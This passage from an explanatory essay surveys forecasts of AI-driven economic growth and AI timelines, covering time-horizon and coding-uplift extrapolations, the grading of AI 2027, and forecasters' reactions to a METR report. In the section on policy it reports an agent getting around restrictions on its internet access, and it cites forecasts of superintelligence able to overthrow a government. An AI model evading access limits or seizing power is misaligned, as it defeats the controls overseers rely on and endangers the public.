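- Cyberattacks using AI don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology itself then advances explosively.

The second assumption involves the weak-link argument again, and coding without downloads is a small example of how that assumption can fail. The third could fail if wages fall as machines replace workers, because the people who would have bought the output may not have the money.

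The five assumptions are probably not all necessary. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% by 2030 although faster research adds well under 1% to productivity. Automation and investment account for nearly all of the growth, so a burst of double-digit growth doesn't seem to need the fifth assumption, though sustaining it for decades probably would. The model also gives Moll and Imas some support, because reaching 15% growth requires AI to do almost half of all cognitive work within four years, and the "substantial" scenario leaves GDP only 8.3% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI.

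Moll and Imas have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They would still win if growth reached 12%, so a win would not show that their baseline was right.

### The case for much faster growth

People who expect an explosion in growth can point out that the idea comes from economics. Matt Clancy, who took the sceptic's side in a published debate with Tamay Besiroglu, acknowledges in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* that fairly mainstream models imply much faster growth once AI can do any mental work a person can. This makes it harder to dismiss Amodei or Aschenbrenner as people who don't understand growth.

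They also have some support from history. In the debate, Asterisk Magazine's *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy grants that growth has accelerated before and that a few Asian economies grew at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. He objects that a sudden influx of intelligence did not cause any of these episodes. The Asian economies do show that a country can build factories, move workers and install machines at that speed. But they were copying existing technology, and an economy at the frontier would have to invent new technology, or have AI invent it.

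In one cautious estimate, Daron Acemoglu of MIT calculated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, based on how many existing tasks it could do more cheaply. Tyler Cowen objects, in an *Economist* article reprinted in Hindustan Times as *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, that the gains look small "because it is assumed ai will not be doing new things". Counting existing tasks would indeed have missed most of the value of electricity. Acemoglu's figure may therefore be far too low, but that is no reason to prefer 15% to 4%.

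Formal models have not settled the matter either. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that Epoch AI's model of automation produces surges in growth more easily than expected. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, simulated AI's effect on research with US data and found an explosion only for unlikely combinations of parameter values. But they set aside human-level AI as science fiction, so their result is weak evidence about what would happen if companies built it. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a 2026 paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti that stresses weak links puts output 4% higher by 2040 and suggests that an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Under other assumptions, the growth rate in the same paper's model heads towards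 infinity.

### Why the two sides don't converge

Most economists who answer surveys expect little change in economic growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public about the US economy. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, compared with government and private forecasts of about 2%. The economists expected no major break with the past, citing slow adoption, an ageing population, possible shortages of infrastructure and the economic effects of earlier technologies.

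The researchers also asked economists to suppose that AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, with robots able to help in any home or factory. The economists still expected growth of only 3.5%. Obstacles such as slow adoption are good reasons to expect a delay, but it is harder to see why they would hold growth to 3.5% for decades if machines could cheaply do nearly everything.

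Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Experts also disagreed more within each group than between groups. Since AI company employees gave the same median forecast as economists, the executives and researchers who publicly predict 10% or 100% growth may not be typical even of their own companies.

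Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the two sides had an unusually good opportunity to persuade each other but ended further apart. In it, 89 forecasters with strong records and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100. The organizers rewarded participants for explaining their reasoning and for predicting what the other group would say. The forecasters' median fell from 5% to 2.5% over the tournament, while the experts' stayed at 25%.

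The organizers then tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarize the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts still didn't converge, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

The essay, written by a sceptic, concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak. A growth model that predicts either ordinary or infinite growth, depending on its assumptions, gives a reasonable person little reason to change their mind. People therefore rely on beliefs formed over a lifetime, nearly all of them from experience unrelated to AI. They will start with a low probability of acceleration if they have watched many celebrated technologies leave growth at 2%, and a high one if they have watched AI pass one supposed limit after another.

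This explanation fits the survey, and it implies that better benchmark scores won't do much to settle the disagreement, since most economists already accept that AI may become very capable. Several years of fast productivity growth outside the technology industry could do more, but any such evidence may take a while to appear. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, almost all the difference between the modest path and the extreme one comes after 2027.

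## What do forecasters expect, and how good has their record been?

In late 2026, forecasts of when AI will match the best human experts range from 2027 to 2050 and beyond. The forecasters have mostly seen the same models and test scores, but they disagree about what should count as a match, whether progress will keep speeding up, and whether anyone will deliberately slow it down. In recent years they have tended to underestimate AI's test scores and to expect AI to change ordinary work and politics sooner than it has.

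### Turning a time horizon into a date

A forecast based on time horizons needs a starting value, a target and a rule for how long each doubling takes. The starting value is Naam's estimate of about four hours for the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. The target comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027* and head of the group that published it. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he guessed that AI could take over software engineering once its 80% horizon reached one year of human work. He also estimated that horizons were doubling every four months.

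A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 500 times four hours, so reaching it takes nine doublings. With a constant doubling time they take 36 months, which gives March 2029. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take

4 × (1 − 0.9⁹)/0.1 = 24.5 months

and the date is March 2028.

The target horizon is a guess. Kokotajlo used three years until Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to cut it to one. Someone could defend a much shorter target, because a large software project may consist mostly of tasks that each take a week or two. If so, an AI that reliably finished 80-hour tasks could work through a project of any size. But the AI Futures Project has conceded that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

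| 80% horizon needed | Doublings | Date if each takes 4 months | Date if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 4.3 | August 2027 | June 2027 |
| One working year | 9 | March 2029 | March 2028 |
| Three working years | 10.6 | September 2029 | June 2028 |
| Unlimited | No finite number | Never | July 2029 |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, the choice of target matters much less. An unlimited horizon would then arrive only 16 months after a one-year horizon, whereas with a constant doubling time it would never arrive.

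The starting value is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The two ends are nearly four doublings apart, or 15 months at Kokotajlo's rate. Naam's figure for real research at OpenAI in October 2026 is 16 minutes. From there, constant four-month doublings would not reach a working year until early 2031, though his scale is not quite the same as METR's.

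### Measuring the help instead of the task

Because of these problems, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the most weight to a different quantity, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace the engineers. The wait is then

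5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months

which gives May 2028. The group's full model puts the target at 32 rather than 20, but that adds less than four months. Today's uplift matters more. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly the lowest believable value, and starting from there the date moves to spring 2030.

The five-month doubling time relies heavily on surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that means a doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date and because colleagues he respects thought the trend was slower. He rightly argues that exaggeration by employees would affect the doubling time only if the exaggeration had grown. But it could well have grown, since people may become more enthusiastic about a tool as those around them do.

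The group also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. I find this less impressive than he does, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three calculations, and all three use the same model of how fast compute and methods improve. The group acknowledges that it may have leaned towards values that confirmed its existing views.

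### Different dates for different things

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" could take over AI research. A "top-expert-dominating AI" would be at least as good as the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

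Other forecasters use broader or more physical tests. Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, asks about a "general AI" that can, among other things, control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

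In the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. In another episode, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date or chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
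| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Eli Lifland mid-2030 | Unclear |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier than in April | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
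| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | No slowing down |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any expert | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 | None |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | No major disruption to science |
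| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Arrival before 2100 |

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from these differences. An AI could replace every programmer at a software company years before any AI could assemble a model car or do every job more cheaply than people. The AI Impacts answers also date from December 2024, the month OpenAI released the full version of o1, so the researchers surveyed had seen very little of what reasoning models can do.

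The expert panel gave about an 80% chance that the milestone would arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median date only if it does. The chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or roughly 40%, so the date by which the panel thinks arrival is more likely than not is later than 2050.

### After METR's report

Several forecasters moved their dates much earlier in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In the AI Futures Project's response, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, and Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all". They argued that, if METR was right, AI was already speeding up research by as much as *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later.

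Progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace takes 12 at twice that pace. METR's range runs from 1.3 times the old pace, at which the same progress takes about 18 months, to 3 times, at which it takes 8. If the pace keeps rising, it would take even less time.

METR's Ajeya Cotra thought some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", Mother Jones reported. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to start automating AI research as it already has mathematics. That could soon lead to billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and think much faster. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, expects much faster gains within the next year or two, and gave his reasons in public lectures.

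Naam wasn't persuaded. He thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He gives more weight to OpenAI's and Google's data on real work, which he thinks already contradict the short forecasts. According to Mother Jones, other critics point to OpenAI's much smaller speed-up and, like Ord, note that money and compute may not keep growing as they have.

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, begins by observing that the largest and fastest change in human history is very unlikely to start in any particular year. He accepts that AI is improving rapidly, and doubts only that it will transform the world as quickly and completely as Kokotajlo expects. He concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. A low starting probability is reasonable, but it should rise with each result that sceptics thought unlikely.

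Mowshowitz hardly changed his mind either, but for the opposite reason. He thinks people could have learned most of this months earlier by believing what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own progress. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year.

He is probably right that some forecasters overreacted. METR's estimate covers one company and compares it with its own past. The four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo was already using included some of the faster progress of late 2025 and early 2026, so doubling the pace on top of that trend counts part of the acceleration twice.

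Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil puts it at 20%. Patel, who hosted their discussion, had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Reaching 2029 without an explosion wouldn't fully settle who was right, because Erdil gave that outcome an 80% chance and Kokotajlo just under 50%, which would favor Erdil's view by a factor of only about 1.6. Their longer forecasts differ more, since Erdil's median for the full automation of work is 2040. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, although he agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

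### When AI beat the forecasts

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Williams recounts that AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has since concluded from newer benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

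People who expected fast progress have also underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative" a month after making them. When she made them, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By March, METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours.

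Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar run of surprises. Its author found Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 significantly better than expected, raised his expectations, and then found that Opus 4.6 exceeded those too. Repeated surprises in the same direction suggest that he had not adjusted enough after the first. Even Kokotajlo had expected benchmark trends to slow if they changed at all. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the speed-up that followed.

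### When the forecasts beat AI

*AI 2027* was too early on most of the measures its authors track. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed. By August its estimate was 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. At 75%, every 12 months of the scenario take 16 months in reality, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

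The rise from 65% to 75% is weak evidence that events caught up with the predictions, because the group also changed its grading. It dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and compute, and began to estimate the uplift from public and internal models separately.

The individual grades are more informative. The scenario's section on early 2026, called "Coding Automation", was very accurate. Its authors consider the section on mid-2026 more of a miss. China's government had not, as far as they knew, merged the country's AI projects, and the leading American companies had not secured their systems against skilled criminals and insiders. The biggest error was predicting that the public would consider AI more important, since the survey they had chosen showed no increase. Naam adds that the original scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks AI could do by more than a hundredfold.

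Between the start of 2025 and late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of general AI, as the site defines it, moved from about 2031 to October 2032. It moved later even though the best ECI score rose by about 20 points over the same period, more than it rose between GPT-4 and o1. The expected wait stayed at a little over six years throughout. The definition's robotics requirement may justify some of the delay, since better scores in mathematics and programming don't make a robot's hands more dexterous. Forecasters may also have kept choosing a date that felt comfortably distant.

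Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the probability of this at about 6%, using its own, more precise definition.

### What the errors have in common

Nearly all the forecasts that proved too cautious were about tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers, such as olympiad problems and METR's software tasks. The forecasts that predicted change too early were mostly about messier areas, such as work inside companies, computer security, governments and public opinion. A forecaster who treats a test score as a measure of general usefulness will therefore tend to predict the score too late and its effects too early.

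Forecasters have also reacted strongly to the latest news. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Four months later, the group moved its medians about a year and a half earlier. In August 2026, Lifland wrote that his old median of 2030 for a superhuman coder now looked more accurate than the earlier model's 2028. By November he expected a superhuman researcher, a milestone at least as demanding, in 2027.

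Revisions in both directions are a good sign, because a forecaster who always revised the same way could have predicted the changes and should have made them sooner. But a median that can move three years in three months is not reliable to the nearest year.

Forecasts that came true also attract more attention than those that didn't. Williams cites a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well. That is evidence of skill, since he wrote it before ChatGPT existed. Still, many people were writing about the future of AI in 2021, and hardly anyone now checks the scenarios that turned out badly.

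### Forecasts that depend on policy

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had never been clear whether its forecast dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of its authors had assumed no slowdown. It now forecasts what would happen if AI progressed as fast as technically feasible, not what will actually happen, because developers had already begun to hold back.

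In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI stopped other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Epoch AI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so the delays seem to have been short.

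Some AI leaders want to slow down more deliberately. In September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to pace the development of frontier models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump did not, according to The Indian Express. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further that month by proposing a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (listed in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*). Christiano wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence midway through an intelligence explosion, and American companies would then have to keep going even if their own models were getting out of control.

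A lasting slowdown can delay the date much more than a short pause. In the earlier example with constant doublings, a three-month halt would move the one-year horizon from March to June 2029. A rule that permanently lengthened the doubling time from four months to eight would move it to March 2032.

To turn a conditional forecast into an ordinary one, the reader has to supply the probability of a slowdown. If there is a 30% chance of one strong enough to rule out top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, the AI Futures Project's 35–65% becomes about 25–46%. Several of the forecasters publish short dates partly to persuade people to slow down, which can raise that probability, and if they succeed, nobody will learn whether their dates were right.

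### Beyond 2050

Almost all of these forecasts are about when AI will reach some level of ability. Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 is unusual in describing how much more intelligence would follow. Even if we knew that AI would match human experts in 2032, we would not know whether progress would then speed up, stay steady or stop.

Extending today's trends doesn't help with forecasts as far ahead as 2050. If a four-hour horizon doubled every four months from March 2026, it would double 72 times by March 2050. AI could then complete tasks that would take a person about two billion billion years, more than a hundred million times the age of the universe. The measure will stop being meaningful long before then, and forecasters have no data from the conditions that their models based on it would need to describe.

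The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is one of the few groups whose forecasts extend to the end of the century. Its median answers give a 40% chance that the milestone arrives by 2050, and imply a 40% chance that it arrives between 2050 and 2100 and a 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century.
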